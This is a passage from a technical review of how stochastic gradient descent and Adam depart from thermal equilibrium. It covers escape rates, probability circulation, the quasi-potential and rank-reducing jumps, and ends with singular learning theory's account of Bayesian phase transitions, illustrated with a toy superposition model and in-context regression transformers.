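Liu and colleagues trained GPT-2 with Adam rather than SGD. Their calculations used a simplified version of Adam that moves every weight by exactly η in the direction given by the sign of its gradient. When noise dominates the gradient, this method also has a temperature, but it is proportional to ησ instead of ησ². The noise σ is inversely proportional to the square root of the batch size m, so the temperature is proportional to η/√m.

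This greatly changes escape times. If the ratio of barrier to temperature is 10, doubling the batch size raises it to about 14 under the simplified Adam, which makes escape take about 60 times as long. Under SGD the factor was 22,000. A temperature measured as learning rate over batch size therefore can't be carried over from one optimiser to the other.

Adam doesn't give all the weights the same temperature either. Mandt and colleagues showed that SGD would sample exactly from the posterior if it divided each step by the full covariance of the noise. Adam and its relatives divide by something closer to the square root of the variance. If two weights have noise variances that differ by a factor of 100, their temperatures differ by a factor of 100 under SGD and about 10 under a simplified Adam that leaves out the averaging of gradients over many steps. Momentum, the averaging commonly added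 to SGD, makes the temperature ten times higher by Mandt and colleagues' formula at the usual setting, in which 90% of the previous step carries over.

### Cooling and freezing

Most training runs lower the learning rate towards the end, which cools the weights. But the learning rate is also the step size, so a colder network takes longer to settle. Liu and colleagues calculated that the fastest way to cool one valley direction under SGD is to halve the learning rate at once and then lower it in proportion to 1/(1 + t/t_h), where t_h = 2/(aη), a is the curvature and η is the starting learning rate. With a starting rate of 0.1, t_h is 10 steps for a curvature of 2 but 1,000 steps for a curvature of 0.02. During a quick decay, the sharp directions are therefore at the current temperature while the flatter ones are still warmer. In the GPT-2 experiment, the loss was lowest at a final learning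 rate of about 0.00005 and rose below that, which the team attributes to cooling too fast for equilibrium.

Movement between basins stops much earlier. In the double-well example, the weight escapes about every 6,600 steps at a learning rate of 0.1 and every two million at 0.05. A run that spends 20,000 steps at each rate will probably change wells during the first half and stay in one well during the second. Wang and Wang suggest, as an unproven interpretation, that something similar happens in normalised networks, where large effective steps early in training determine each basin's share and small steps later determine only the distribution inside each basin.

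Cooling can also happen at a constant learning rate. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-Driven Exploration and Transient Freezing Select Flat Minima in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, trained a small network on MNIST and switched to full-batch gradient descent at various points, so that the network settled to the bottom of whichever valley it was in. Early switches led to solutions that made different mistakes on the test images. Switches after a certain point, which the team calls the freezing time, all led to similar solutions. Stronger noise delayed freezing and led to flatter solutions, although test accuracy hardly changed.

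Yang and colleagues explain this with a model of two equally deep valleys that become flatter as training proceeds. Because the noise follows the curvature, it weakens as the valleys flatten, while the barrier between them grows. At a given barrier height, stronger noise reduces the preference for the flatter valley. For example, if the barrier is 12 times the temperature in the sharper valley and 15 times in the flatter one, the flatter valley's long-run share is about 96%. Doubling the noise halves both ratios and reduces the share to 83%. But stronger noise also keeps the network moving between valleys until the barrier is higher, when the preference for the flatter valley is stronger. In the model, this second effect outweighs the first.

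On this account, the final solution depends on when movement between the valleys stops, so the outcome is under kinetic control even though heat drives the movement. The experiment doesn't show that the real network crossed barriers, because noise could also have moved it between valleys before any barrier separated them.

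## How stochastic gradient descent departs from equilibrium, from 2018

If SGD were a thermal process, a long enough run would visit each solution in a fixed proportion set by its free energy. Three things can prevent this. Probability can keep circulating among states even after each state's share of it has stopped changing. The noise can be stronger in some places than in others, which changes the shares themselves. Some transitions can also be irreversible, so that probability slowly moves from one state to another and never returns.

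### Circulation in a stationary state

The first section's ring has three equally occupied states, a clockwise rate of 2 and an anticlockwise rate of 1, so the walker completes one net clockwise lap every three units of time on average. If the ring were at equilibrium, the ratio of the rates would imply that each clockwise step lowers the free energy by T ln 2. After a full lap, the first state would have to lie 3T ln 2 below itself, which is impossible.

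In training, circulation can arise when the batch noise pushes several weights at once. Suppose the loss is (x² + 3y²)/2 and noise of strength 0.1 acts on each weight. Suppose also that the pushes on x and y have a correlation of 0.5, because an example that raises one weight usually raises the other. After a joint push, y returns to zero three times as fast as x, so the weights tend to move out diagonally and come back along the x-axis in a clockwise loop. The average flow takes about 13 units of time to complete one loop, while a single displacement fades within about one unit, so the circulation is much slower than the random jitter.

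If the noise in x and y were uncorrelated, there would be no circulation, even if it were far stronger in x than in y, because each weight would behave like a separate particle on a spring. More generally, the circulation near a minimum vanishes when the noise covariance and the Hessian have the same principal axes. In the theory of Xie and colleagues, the noise is proportional to the Hessian, so it would cause no circulation there.

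Chaudhari and Soatto (2017), in *Stochastic gradient descent performs variational inference, converges to limit cycles*, studied the general case. They defined a potential Φ such that the stationary density is exp(−Φ/T), with T = η/(2m). Assuming a unique stationary distribution exists, they proved that SGD lowers a free energy whose energy term is Φ. But Φ equals the loss only if the noise is equally strong in every direction and at every point. Otherwise, the weights where SGD spends the most time need not be minima of the loss.

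The part of the gradient that Φ does not account for drives the circulation. Chaudhari and Soatto's conclusion that the most likely paths are closed loops depends on an assumption they took from thermodynamics, that this part of the gradient has zero divergence. They also treat unequal noise as sufficient for circulation, but the case of uncorrelated pushes is a counterexample.

They measured the noise in networks trained on MNIST and on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two sets of small colour photographs. The rank of its covariance was only 0.3% to 2% of the number of weights, so the noise was much stronger in some directions than in others. To look for loops, they trained a small network for 100,000 epochs (passes through the data) and analysed how its weights changed. Purely random changes would contain all frequencies equally, but these changes had extra motion at low frequencies, and the weights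 stayed correlated over long periods. This is weak evidence for loops, because a slow drift along a nearly flat valley would look similar. The full gradient also shrank by a factor of about three during the run, so the network may not have reached a stationary state.

Adhikari and colleagues measured circulation more directly. They used the Hessian and the noise covariance at a minimum to calculate the average area that each pair of weights should sweep out per step. They then trained a seven-weight regression network and a 490-weight linear classifier of shrunken MNIST digits for 10 to 100 million steps. The measured areas closely matched the calculated ones.

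They also tested a law from the physics of systems held out of equilibrium. A path that follows the current is exp(σ) times as likely as its reverse, where σ is the path's entropy production. On the ring, three clockwise steps are eight times as likely as three anticlockwise ones, so σ is ln 8 for the clockwise path. According to the law, the average of exp(−σ) over all paths is exactly 1. The measured average was within 0.02% of 1 for the regression network and within 2% for the classifier.

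Both networks have a loss with a single minimum, so these experiments show circulation inside a basin. *Self-organized learning emerges from coherent coupling of critical neurons* (2025) predicts that currents also destabilise local minima and drive networks from one state to another. Testing this would require a network with several minima.

Adhikari and colleagues also found that the way SGD draws its examples strongly affects the distribution of the weights. They compared drawing every batch independently from the whole dataset with shuffling the data and using each example exactly once per epoch, as most practitioners do. With shuffling, the variances and covariances of the weights at the ends of epochs were about 10,000 times smaller, because the errors of the batches within an epoch nearly cancel. The centre of the distribution also moved slightly away from the minimum of the loss.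 The ratio of learning rate to batch size was the same in both cases, so this ratio alone cannot serve as a temperature.

A method's distance from equilibrium also depends on the problem. *Stochastic Gradient Descent-like relaxation is equivalent to Metropolis dynamics in discrete optimization* (2023) analyses an SGD-like algorithm for problems with discrete variables. The algorithm violates detailed balance, but in practice it behaves almost like an equilibrium process with a temperature set by the batch size.

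### Noise that varies from place to place

Noise that varies with position can change the final shares even in one dimension, where the stationary current is zero because there is no loop for it to circulate around. Suppose a single weight has two wells, with losses of 0 and 0.2, separated by a barrier that peaks at a loss of 1. The noise strength is 0.1 on the first well's side of the barrier and 0.05 on the second's.

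The weight has to climb 1 to leave the first well, which is 10 times the noise there, and 0.8 to leave the second, which is 16 times the noise there. Ignoring prefactors, the escape rate from the first well is therefore e⁶, or about 400, times the rate from the second, so the weight spends nearly all its time in the second well, which has the higher loss. If the noise were 0.1 everywhere, the exponents would be 10 and 8, and the weight would spend e², or about 7, times as long in the well with the lower loss as in the other.

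In the long run, the weight crosses the barrier equally often in both directions, so detailed balance holds. But the loss no longer serves as the energy, because the loss alone would give the wrong prediction of which side of the barrier the weight favors.

SGD's noise varies in this way because examples differ in how sharply their losses curve. If an example has slope g and curvature h at the minimum w*, its slope at a nearby weight w is g + h(w − w*). *Dynamic of Stochastic Gradient Descent with State-Dependent Noise* (2020) derives the resulting variance for a single weight:

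var(g) + 2 cov(g, h)(w − w*) + var(h)(w − w*)².

The noise is constant only if all the examples have the same curvature, as the two examples in the first section did. Otherwise it eventually grows with distance from the minimum, so large excursions are more common than in a Boltzmann distribution.

### Steep directions that fluctuate more than flat ones

In a thermal system, a variable fluctuates most where the energy surface is flattest. *How neural networks find generalizable solutions* (2020) reports the opposite in networks trained with SGD at several batch sizes and learning rates. Adhikari and colleagues credit the finding to Feng and Tu, who called it the inverse variance–flatness relation.

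The measurement starts by splitting the motion of the weights late in training into principal directions, ordered by variance. As described in *Stochastic Gradient Descent and Anomaly of Variance-flatness Relation in Artificial Neural Networks* (2022), the flatness F along each direction is the distance between the nearest points on either side of the minimum where the loss is e times its minimum value. The variance was roughly proportional to 1/F⁴.

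If the valley is quadratic, its curvature is proportional to 1/F², so each assumption about the noise predicts what should happen when the flatness doubles:

| Assumption | Variance when the flatness doubles |
|---|---|
| Noise equally strong in every direction | 4 times larger |
| Noise variance proportional to curvature | Unchanged |
| The "earthquake" model | 4 times smaller |
| Shuffled epochs, with batch noise proportional to curvature and weights recorded at the ends of epochs | 16 times smaller |
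| Measured relation | About 16 times smaller |

Adhikari and colleagues devised the earthquake model to find out whether the inverse relation requires a current. At each step, the whole loss surface shifts by a small random amount, and the weights move down the gradient of the shifted surface. A small shift changes the gradient a lot in directions where the surface curves sharply, so those directions receive much more noise. The weights are in equilibrium on a different surface, whose curvatures are the inverses of the original ones. This produces the inverse relation without a current, so the relation is not evidence of circulation.

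The fourth row combines Adhikari and colleagues' approximation for shuffled batches with noise proportional to the Hessian. This combination gives the measured power, but that does not establish that shuffling is the cause. Weights recorded at every step would also include the swings within each epoch. *Weight fluctuations in (deep) linear neural networks* (2023) derives an inverse relation for linear networks. All these results compare directions within one valley, so they don't directly show whether SGD is more likely to settle in a flat minimum than a sharp one.

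### The quasi-potential

When the loss no longer gives the right shares and escape times, another function can take its place. For weak noise, mathematicians use the quasi-potential, which they construct by giving every path a cost. For one weight, the probability of a path falls roughly as exp(−cost), with

cost = ∫ (dθ/dt + L′)²/(4D) dt.

The action of a path measures how unlikely the path is. It is zero for rolling downhill, with dθ/dt = −L′. The most likely way up is the same motion in reverse, dθ/dt = +L′, which has action ∫ (L′/D) dθ. The quasi-potential of a point, measured from a given well, is the smallest action of any path from the well to that point. If D is constant, this is the rise in loss divided by D, which is the exponent in Kramers' formula. In the example with two noise strengths, the quasi-potential at the barrier is 10 from the first well and 16 from the second.

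According to *Quasi-potential as an implicit regularizer for the loss function* (2019), SGD minimises the quasi-potential in the long run instead of the loss. When there are several wells, one first calculates how difficult it is to get from each well to every other, then combines these values into a single global function.

When probability circulates, the most likely path uphill is no longer the reverse of the path downhill, and the sum of the barriers around a loop can depend on the direction of travel. Suppose the transitions between three solutions A, B and C have the barriers below, and each rate is exp(−barrier).

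| Passage | Cost | Cost with a higher pass between B and C |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | 6 | 6 |
| B to A | 6 | 6 |
| B to C | 4 | 7 |
| C to B | 8 | 11 |
| C to A | 4 | 4 |
| A to C | 8 | 8 |
| **Long-run shares of A, B and C** | 79%, 10%, 11% | 56%, 41%, 3% |

At first, B empties into A through C. Raising the barrier between B and C equally in both directions slows this route, and B's share rises from 10% to 41%. In a flask at equilibrium, raising a barrier would not change the final shares. With circulation, the final shares depend on the barriers, so the chemist's division between kinetic and thermodynamic questions no longer holds. It is not known whether circulation in SGD is strong enough to affect a real network's solutions in this way.

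Two later papers apply the same branch of mathematics, large deviations theory, to losses with many minima. *What is the long-run distribution of stochastic gradient descent?* (2024) is about where SGD ends up, and *The global convergence time of stochastic gradient descent in non-convex landscapes* (2025) is about how long it takes to get there.

### Escape when the noise follows the loss

With a squared loss, each example's gradient is the network's error on that example multiplied by the gradient of the network's output, so the noise shrinks as the errors shrink. In *Power-law escape rate of SGD*, Mori, Ziyin and colleagues (2021) derive a noise covariance of approximately 2LH/m near a minimum, where L is the current loss and H is the Hessian at the minimum. This resembles the noise in Xie and colleagues' theory, except that its strength also changes with the loss.

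Along a direction with curvature H, the noise strength is then D = ηHL/m. Putting this into the integral for the cheapest climb, from a minimum with loss L_a to a pass with loss L_b, gives

cost = (m/ηH) ln(L_b/L_a).

The cost depends on the ratio of the two losses instead of their difference. With its prefactors, the escape rate is

√(H_a|H_b|)/(2π) × (L_b/L_a)^−(m/(ηH_a) + 1 − n/2),

where H_a and H_b are the curvatures along the escape route at the minimum and at the pass, and n is the number of directions in which the minimum is appreciably curved.

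If m/(ηH_a) is 10 and n is 1, the power-law factor is about one in 1,450 for a minimum with a loss of 0.1 and a pass at 0.2. For a minimum with a loss of 0.01 and a pass at 0.11, it is about one in 86 billion, although the barrier is the same height. When the barrier is small compared with the loss at the minimum, the formula reduces to the Arrhenius form with a temperature of ηH_aL_a/m, so a network that fits its data better has a lower temperature at the same learning rate and batch size.

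The formula also implies that SGD more easily leaves a minimum that is curved in many directions. A minimum is stable only if n is less than 2(m/(ηH_a) + 1), or 22 in this example. There is almost no noise in directions with almost no curvature, so the weights barely move in those directions.

The derivation assumes that an example's error is unrelated to the size of its output gradient, that the steep directions stay the same throughout the basin, and that one escape route dominates. Mori and colleagues found that the first assumption held closely throughout training in a small MNIST network. In larger networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, the noise was roughly proportional to the loss only late in training.

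This conflicts with Chaudhari and Soatto's conclusion that the noise hardly depends on the weights. They found that the spectrum of the noise covariance was almost the same at 20%, 40% and 100% of training. The disagreement may partly come from differences in the networks and the stage of training, since Mori and colleagues also found that at first the noise did not fall with the loss.

To test the escape formula, Mori and colleagues trained a network with ten hidden units until its loss levelled off at about 0.035. They then changed the learning rate and batch size, and timed how long the loss took to rise above various thresholds, averaging over 100 runs. The times followed a power law with the exponent the formula predicts for n = 9. The researchers had estimated n at around 10 from the Hessian, and chose 9 because it fitted the results. The test confirms the formula for how often the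 loss reaches a given height, but a run that crosses a threshold has not necessarily passed into another basin. Their other test used a linear regression, which had only one basin.

### Transitions without a return

If L_a is zero, the formula gives an escape rate of zero. A network that fits every training example exactly has no gradient on any batch, so SGD stops there at any learning rate. A run can reach such a solution but cannot leave it. The closest parallel in chemistry is a product that escapes from the flask as a gas.

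Wang and Jacot (2023), in *Implicit bias of SGD in L2-regularized linear DNNs*, proved that one-way transitions can also occur when the noise never stops completely. They studied linear networks with at least three weight matrices, trained with weight decay to fill in the missing entries of a matrix. The loss of such a network can have local minima whose matrices have different ranks. Random batches can carry SGD down to a minimum of lower rank, but they have no chance of carrying it up again.

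A simplified case with three layers shows why. Suppose one singular value of the network's matrix is the product of three equal weights w. The gradient from the data is proportional to the other two weights, so it contributes gw², where g depends on the example drawn. Weight decay with coefficient λ contributes −2λw, and so

dw/dt = gw² − 2λw.

If g cannot exceed G on any example, a weight below 2λ/G shrinks whichever examples SGD draws. Noise remains in other directions, but in this one it fades faster than weight decay does as w shrinks. Langevin noise of constant strength would eventually push w back over the threshold. With only two layers, the equation would be dw/dt = gw − 2λw, which has no such threshold.

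The theorem assumes that the weight decay is weak enough, that the learning rate is small enough for that decay, and that SGD draws entries independently at every step. The proof that jumps can happen relies on SGD drawing entries from only r columns of the matrix for a long stretch, so that the weights for the other columns decay and the rank falls to r or less. For a matrix with two columns, the stretch takes roughly 1/(λη) steps, and its probability is 1/2 raised to the number of steps. With λ = 0.1 and η = 0.2, this is 50 steps and a probability of about 10⁻¹⁵. If SGD instead goes through all the entries in shuffled order each epoch, such a stretch may be impossible. Wang and Jacot acknowledge that the average wait for a jump can be extremely long.

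In their experiments, jumps came much sooner than this bound suggests. They used a 2 × 2 matrix with three known entries, where one value of the missing entry gives rank 1 and any other gives rank 2. Full gradient descent almost always ends at rank 2 when the missing value is large. With λ = 0.1 and η = 0.2, a three-layer network trained with SGD jumped to rank 1 after about 2,000 steps. The network settled at rank 2 if they switched to weaker decay and a lower learning rate before the jump, but filled in the missing entry correctly if they switched afterward. On a harder version of the problem, none of five three-layer networks jumped within 5,000 steps, but all five four-layer networks did.

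These learning rates are large, and the theorem rules out a return only for small enough ones. A later section discusses a 2026 report of escape to higher rank.

The theorem also implies that SGD would eventually reduce the rank to 1 or less, even if the data require a higher rank. In that case, the long-run distribution doesn't describe good training, because the useful solution is an intermediate stage, and someone has to stop the run or reduce the noise before the rank falls too far. In the saddle-to-saddle sequence, by contrast, the rank rises.

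### Degenerate regions

Noise can also vanish where the network still makes errors, if its output stops responding to the weights. Suppose a network with weights u and v outputs uv, and its target is +1 for half of the examples and −1 for the rest. The average loss is (u²v² + 1)/2, so the minima form a cross where u = 0 or v = 0. The loss surface has no curvature in any direction at the centre of the cross, but curves in one direction elsewhere on it.

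SGD with one example per step changes u by −ηgv and v by −ηgu, where g = uv − y is the error on an example with target y. Multiplying out the squares gives

new (u² − v²) = (1 − η²g²) × old (u² − v²).

On the cross, g² is 1, so at a learning rate of 0.1 the difference shrinks by 1% per step and halves every 69 steps. A run that starts at u = 1 and v = 0 gradually moves to the centre, where every example's gradient is zero, and stays there. Full gradient descent would not move from that starting point.

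A Bayesian posterior is also concentrated near the centre, but much less than SGD is. With 10,000 examples and a standard normal prior for each weight, about 14% of the posterior probability has both weights within 0.1 of zero. After 5,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.1, nearly every SGD run would be in that region.

*Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) calls this effect the "law of balance". It applies when multiplying one set of weights by a number and dividing another by the same number does not change the loss. Huang and Deng also describe exact stationary distributions for diagonal linear networks, whose layers multiply each input by its own weight. Ergodicity can break down in these networks, meaning that even an endless run does not visit all the states that other runs reach.

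The forum post *degeneracies are sticky for sgd* examines SGD on toy landscapes of this kind, including whether its weights end up distributed like a Bayesian posterior at low temperature. In *Almost Bayesian*, Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2026) conclude that they do, with qualifications, for vanilla SGD with reasonable settings. They model late training as diffusion through a porous material, in which degeneracies strongly affect how the weights move. They find that if SGD reaches a local steady state, that state is effectively a posterior at a changed temperature, corrected for how accessible different weights are. Because the steady state is local, their result does not determine what share of runs ends in each region.

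## Stages as phase changes of the Bayesian posterior, from 2023

The Bayesian posterior might predict the order in which solutions appear during training, even if SGD doesn't end in each solution with the probability the posterior assigns to it. As the number of training examples grows, the posterior typically shifts from simple solutions with a high loss to more complex ones with a lower loss. Training runs often pass through solutions in a similar order. Since 2023, researchers have studied whether the shifts in the posterior explain the order seen in training.

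### The local free energy

A phase of a model is a region of weight space dominated by one kind of solution. Its share of the posterior is proportional to exp(−F), where F is its local free energy. In singular learning theory, Sumio Watanabe's mathematical theory of models such as neural networks, F for a large number n of training examples is approximately

F ≈ nL + λ ln n + c.

Here n is the number of examples (written M in earlier sections), L is the loss of the best solution in the phase, λ is its local learning coefficient, and c collects the terms that hardly change with n.

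The first term is the total loss over all n examples, so it measures fit.

The second term measures how precisely the weights must be set. Suppose moving one weight a distance w from its best value raises the loss by w²/2. The posterior includes values of w up to about 1/√n, because beyond that distance the total loss over n examples makes them improbable. This range shrinks as n^(−1/2), which adds ½ ln n to the free energy, so this direction contributes ½ to λ. A direction in which the loss stays flat contributes nothing. If the loss rises only as w⁴, the range shrinks as n^(−1/4) and the contribution is ¼. The local learning coefficient is therefore half the number of parameters that must be set precisely, plus a smaller contribution from each nearly flat direction.

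The third term includes the contribution of the prior.

The posterior has a temperature of 1/n, so adding examples changes it much as cooling changes a mixture at equilibrium. A simple phase with a higher loss is like state B in the first section, which stopped being favored as the system cooled.

Suppose phase β has a lower loss than phase α but a higher λ. The two free energies are equal when

n(L_α − L_β) = (λ_β − λ_α) ln n + (c_β − c_α).

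The left side grows linearly with n and the right side only logarithmically, so β eventually dominates the posterior, however small its advantage in loss. But the formula is an approximation for large n, and it doesn't give how large n has to be.

### Solutions shaped like polygons

Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, tested the formula on a network small enough for them to calculate its terms. (This is a different Chen from the one in the peptide study.) Elhage and colleagues had introduced the toy model in 2022 to study how networks represent more features than they have hidden units. Its input is a list of six numbers. Five are zero, and the other, in a random position, is between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into two numbers and then tries to reconstruct all six, using

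output = ReLU(WᵀWx + b),

where x is the input, W is a matrix with two rows and six columns, and b contains six biases. The loss is the squared error, summed over the outputs and averaged over inputs.

Each column of W represents one of the six inputs and can be drawn as an arrow in a plane. When an input is active, every output whose arrow points in a similar direction also responds a little, which causes errors. Negative biases suppress some of this interference. Chen and colleagues proved that the gradient is zero when the arrows point to the corners of certain regular polygons. All six inputs have a corner in the 6-gon, but only five do in the 5-gon, where the network always outputs zero for the sixth.

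The 5-gon has a loss of 0.06874. Most of this, about 0.056, comes from the input it does not represent, and the rest comes from interference among the other five. The 6-gon represents all six inputs and has more interference, but its loss is lower, at 0.04819.

The learning coefficients follow from counting parameters. The network has 12 weights and 6 biases, but rotating all the arrows together doesn't change the loss, which leaves 17 directions that can affect it. In the 6-gon, all 17 do, so λ is 17/2, or 8.5. In the 5-gon, the ignored input's arrow and bias can change somewhat without affecting the loss. That removes three more directions, so λ is 14/2, or 7.

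For c, Chen and colleagues used only the contribution of the prior, which was a standard normal distribution for every parameter. The 6-gon needs longer arrows and larger biases, so its c is higher by 2.7535. The crossing is therefore where

0.02055n = 1.5 ln n + 2.7535,

which gives n = 601. The odds change quickly around this point:

| Number of examples | Phase favoured by the formula | Odds against the other phase |
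|---|---|---|
| 400 | 5-gon | 34 to 1 |
| 500 | 5-gon | 6 to 1 |
| 601 | Neither | 1 to 1 |
| 700 | 6-gon | 6 to 1 |
| 1,000 | 6-gon | 1,700 to 1 |

The constants matter at these sample sizes. Without them, the crossing would be at about 445. Chen and colleagues left out some contributions to c, such as the exact curvature of the loss, so we shouldn't expect the formula to predict the crossing to within a few examples.

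### Checking the crossing by sampling

To test whether the posterior changes in this way, Chen and colleagues sampled it with a Markov chain Monte Carlo method, a random walk designed to visit each region in proportion to its posterior probability. For each value of n, they generated 10 datasets and ran six chains on each from random starting points. They classified the samples mainly by counting the corners of the shape formed by the arrows. The 6-gon became more common than the 5-gon between 600 and 700 examples.

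They repeated the test with fewer inputs. With five inputs, the posterior changed from the 4-gon to the 5-gon, as the formula predicted. With four inputs, the 4-gon has zero loss, and it dominated the posterior at every sample size.

These results support the formula, with two cautions. Below about 400 examples, the posterior is so spread out that many samples don't clearly belong to any polygon. The paper also defines the loss inconsistently, with a factor of ½ in front of the squared error in its probability model but not in the loss used to predict the crossing. Including the factor would move the predicted crossing to about 1,300 examples. The sampling presumably left it out too, since its results agree with the prediction.

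The sampler was meant to measure the equilibrium shares, but with 4,000 examples it was under kinetic control. The formula overwhelmingly favours the 6-gon at that size, yet most chains started in a variant of the 5-gon and rarely left it, because the posterior is so concentrated around each solution. The measured share of the 6-gon therefore depended mainly on how many chains had started there.

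### SGD on the same problem

Chen and colleagues then trained the network with SGD on 1,000 examples, using batches of 20 and a learning rate of 0.005. In the first set of experiments, each run started near a 4-gon, with a little random noise added to the parameters, and lasted 4,500 epochs, or 225,000 steps. They chose these starting points so that runs would pass through high-loss solutions, which would make the transitions easier to observe. In the second set, 400 runs started from samples of the posterior for 100 examples and lasted 5,000 epochs.

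In both sets, the loss plateaued at the values calculated for the polygons. About a quarter of 30 runs in the first set moved from one polygon to another. Many transitions were between variants of the 4-gon in which the network ignored different numbers of inputs. The longest reported sequence goes from 4-gons to the 5-gon and then to the "5⁺-gon", which has the same five arrows but always outputs 1/12 for the sixth input instead of zero. Each transition reduced the loss and raised the estimated learning coefficient.

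No observed run went from the 5-gon to the 6-gon, even though the formula favours the 6-gon by 1,700 to 1 at this sample size. Neither set of runs used the random starting weights of ordinary training, so the experiments don't show how often an ordinary run would reach the 6-gon directly.

Chen and colleagues suggest that the transition may be possible but very unlikely at each step. The temperature formula from the section on SGD as a thermal process gives one reason why. If single-example gradients have a variance of 1, a learning rate of 0.005 and a batch size of 20 give SGD a temperature of 0.000125. This is one eighth of the temperature of the posterior for 1,000 examples, which is 0.001. It equals the temperature of a posterior for 8,000 examples, and the sampler had already got stuck at 4,000. A smaller gradient variance would lower SGD's temperature further.

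The shape of the network suggests another reason. When the ignored input's arrow is short and its bias is clearly negative, the ReLU function returns zero for the sixth output on every example. Small changes to the arrow's two coordinates or the bias then have no effect, so their gradient is zero on every batch and SGD cannot move them, however long training continues. A run could leave the 5-gon only from the edge of this flat region, where the sixth output still responds to some inputs. The same three free parameters give the 5-gon its lower λ and hence its advantage in the posterior when data are scarce.

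The 5⁺-gon is a more familiar kind of trap, a true local minimum. Chen and colleagues calculated that all the eigenvalues of its Hessian are positive except for a zero that comes from rotation. A run that settles there would have to increase its loss to reach the 6-gon.

### The Bayesian antecedent hypothesis

Chen and colleagues distinguish a Bayesian transition, in which the posterior shifts from one phase to another as n grows, from a dynamical transition, in which a training run moves from one plateau to another. They acknowledge that either kind can occur without the other. A training run might never make a Bayesian transition if the two phases are far apart or separated by a high barrier, and the change from the 5-gon to the 6-gon may be such a case.

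Their Bayesian antecedent hypothesis holds that, conversely, every dynamical transition in training has a Bayesian transition between the same two phases at some sample size. Training normally moves to a lower loss, so if the constants are ignored, the hypothesis requires λ to rise at every transition. λ rose in all the transitions they saw. When they included the constants, they found a crossing for every transition except two, both between 4-gons in which several outputs were switched off. The analysis of those two was inconclusive because the crossings would occur at very small n, where slight errors in λ or c could remove them.

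The hypothesis also implies that if a run follows the order of the Bayesian crossings, each transition should reduce the loss by less per unit of added λ than the one before. This is because, ignoring constants, a crossing occurs at n/ln n = (increase in λ)/(decrease in loss), and the left side rises with n. The observed transitions fit this pattern, although for one pair the difference is small.

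This is weaker support than it may seem, because polygons with a lower loss mostly have a higher λ in the toy model, so almost any procedure that reduces the loss would also show complexity rising. The estimates of λ for the 4-gons are also rough. The loss is not smooth enough there to give λ a single theoretical value, and the estimation method sometimes gave negative numbers because it moved into a phase with a lower loss.

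The hypothesis also allows a crossing between two phases that both have almost no share of the posterior, such as the 5-gon and the 5⁺-gon. The 5⁺-gon has a loss of 0.06180 and a λ of 8.5, and its c is almost the same as the 5-gon's. By the formula, its posterior weight overtakes the 5-gon's at about 1,600 examples. The 6-gon then has about 180 million times the weight of either, so the crossing has almost no effect on the posterior as a whole. At 1,000 examples, the number used in training, the formula still gives the 5-gon about 30 times the weight of the 5⁺-gon. A run that moved from the 5-gon to the 5⁺-gon therefore moved to a phase with less posterior weight for its own dataset, yet the transition counts in favour of the hypothesis.

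### A sequence of equilibria or a sequence in time

Slowly heated ice melts, and the water later boils. The form changes because the temperature does, and at each temperature the most stable form is present. In Ostwald's sequence, the form changes although the conditions stay the same, and only the last form is the most stable under those conditions.

The Bayesian sequence is of the first kind, with the number of examples in place of temperature. A training run on a fixed dataset is closer to the second. With 1,000 examples, the toy model's posterior is concentrated on the 6-gon throughout training, so it has no stages to match those of the run. The formula puts the change from one variant of the 4-gon to the 5-gon at about 380 examples, but SGD made this change with 1,000, when the 5-gon was already favoured over that variant by hundreds of millions to one.

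The two kinds of sequence lead to different predictions:

| Experiment | Sequence of equilibria | Sequence in time |
|---|---|---|
| Wait longer without changing the data | No change of phase | The next phase can appear |
| Remove examples | The earlier phase returns | The network may stay in the later phase |
| Change the learning speeds without changing the data | No effect on the phase | The order of the phases can change |
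| Start in the later phase | No effect once equilibrium returns | The network can skip the earlier phase |

Some training procedures blur this distinction. When a run draws fresh examples at every step, the number it has seen grows with time, so training steps might substitute for n. But one small step per batch doesn't bring the weights to equilibrium with all the examples seen so far, and the average loss surface stays the same throughout. A falling learning rate could also cool a run through a series of equilibria, but only if the network could cross between phases fast enough to keep up.

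### Transformers that abandon a solution

Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, allow a larger-scale test because they sometimes learn one solution and later replace it with another. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025), Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues studied such a case in a two-layer transformer with 2.65 million parameters.

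The network receives a sequence of 16 pairs (x, y), where x is a list of eight random numbers and y is a weighted sum of them plus noise. The eight weights, called the task, are the same throughout a sequence but differ between sequences. The network has to predict each y from its x and the pairs before it. During training, the tasks come from a fixed set, whose size the researchers varied from one to 32,768. They also trained a network with an unlimited supply of tasks.

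Two solutions matter here. Ridge regression estimates the task from the earlier pairs in the sequence, assuming that any task is possible, so it also works for tasks outside the training set. The memorising solution, which Carroll and colleagues call dMMSE, considers only the tasks in the training set and averages them, weighting each by how well it fits the earlier pairs. At the experiment's noise level, if one task's squared errors add up to 1 more than another's, its weight is about 1/55 as large.

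For any finite set of tasks, the memorising solution has the lower loss on the training distribution. Its advantage is greatest early in a sequence, because one or two pairs may be enough to pick the right task from a short list, while working out eight unknown weights takes at least eight. As the set of tasks grows, the two solutions' predictions become more similar and the difference in loss shrinks.

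The outcome of training depended on the number of tasks:

| Tasks in training | Course of training |
|---|---|
| Very few | The network went straight to the memorising solution |
| 16 to 128 | It first approached ridge regression, then moved to the memorising solution |
| 182 or 256 | It ended between the two solutions |
| 362 or more | It reached ridge regression and stayed there |

The researchers detected the passage through ridge regression by testing the networks on new tasks. In the second group, the error on these tasks first fell towards that of ridge regression, then rose again as the networks specialised. The researchers also compared all the networks' predictions throughout training by projecting them onto the two directions in which the predictions varied most. In this projection, networks trained on more tasks followed paths that bent further towards ridge regression on the way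 to the memorising solution. The two directions account for 27.5% of the variation, so the projection shows only part of what changed.

Carroll and colleagues explain the pattern with the local free energy. With very few tasks, the memorising solution has a lower loss and a lower λ, so ridge regression has no advantage. With more tasks, the memorising solution becomes more complex, and the formula favours ridge regression at first and the memorising solution later. With very many tasks, the difference in loss is so small that training ends before the formula favours the memorising solution.

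To test this, the researchers estimated λ for the fully trained networks. As predicted, the λ of the memorising networks rose with the number of tasks, and it passed that of ridge regression at around the number of tasks where the temporary ridge stage appeared. But it unexpectedly stopped rising above 32 tasks. They suspect that the networks trained on more tasks than this only partly implemented the memorising solution. They estimated the λ of ridge regression from networks trained on very many tasks, and it might be different for a network that passes through ridge regression on its way to another solution.

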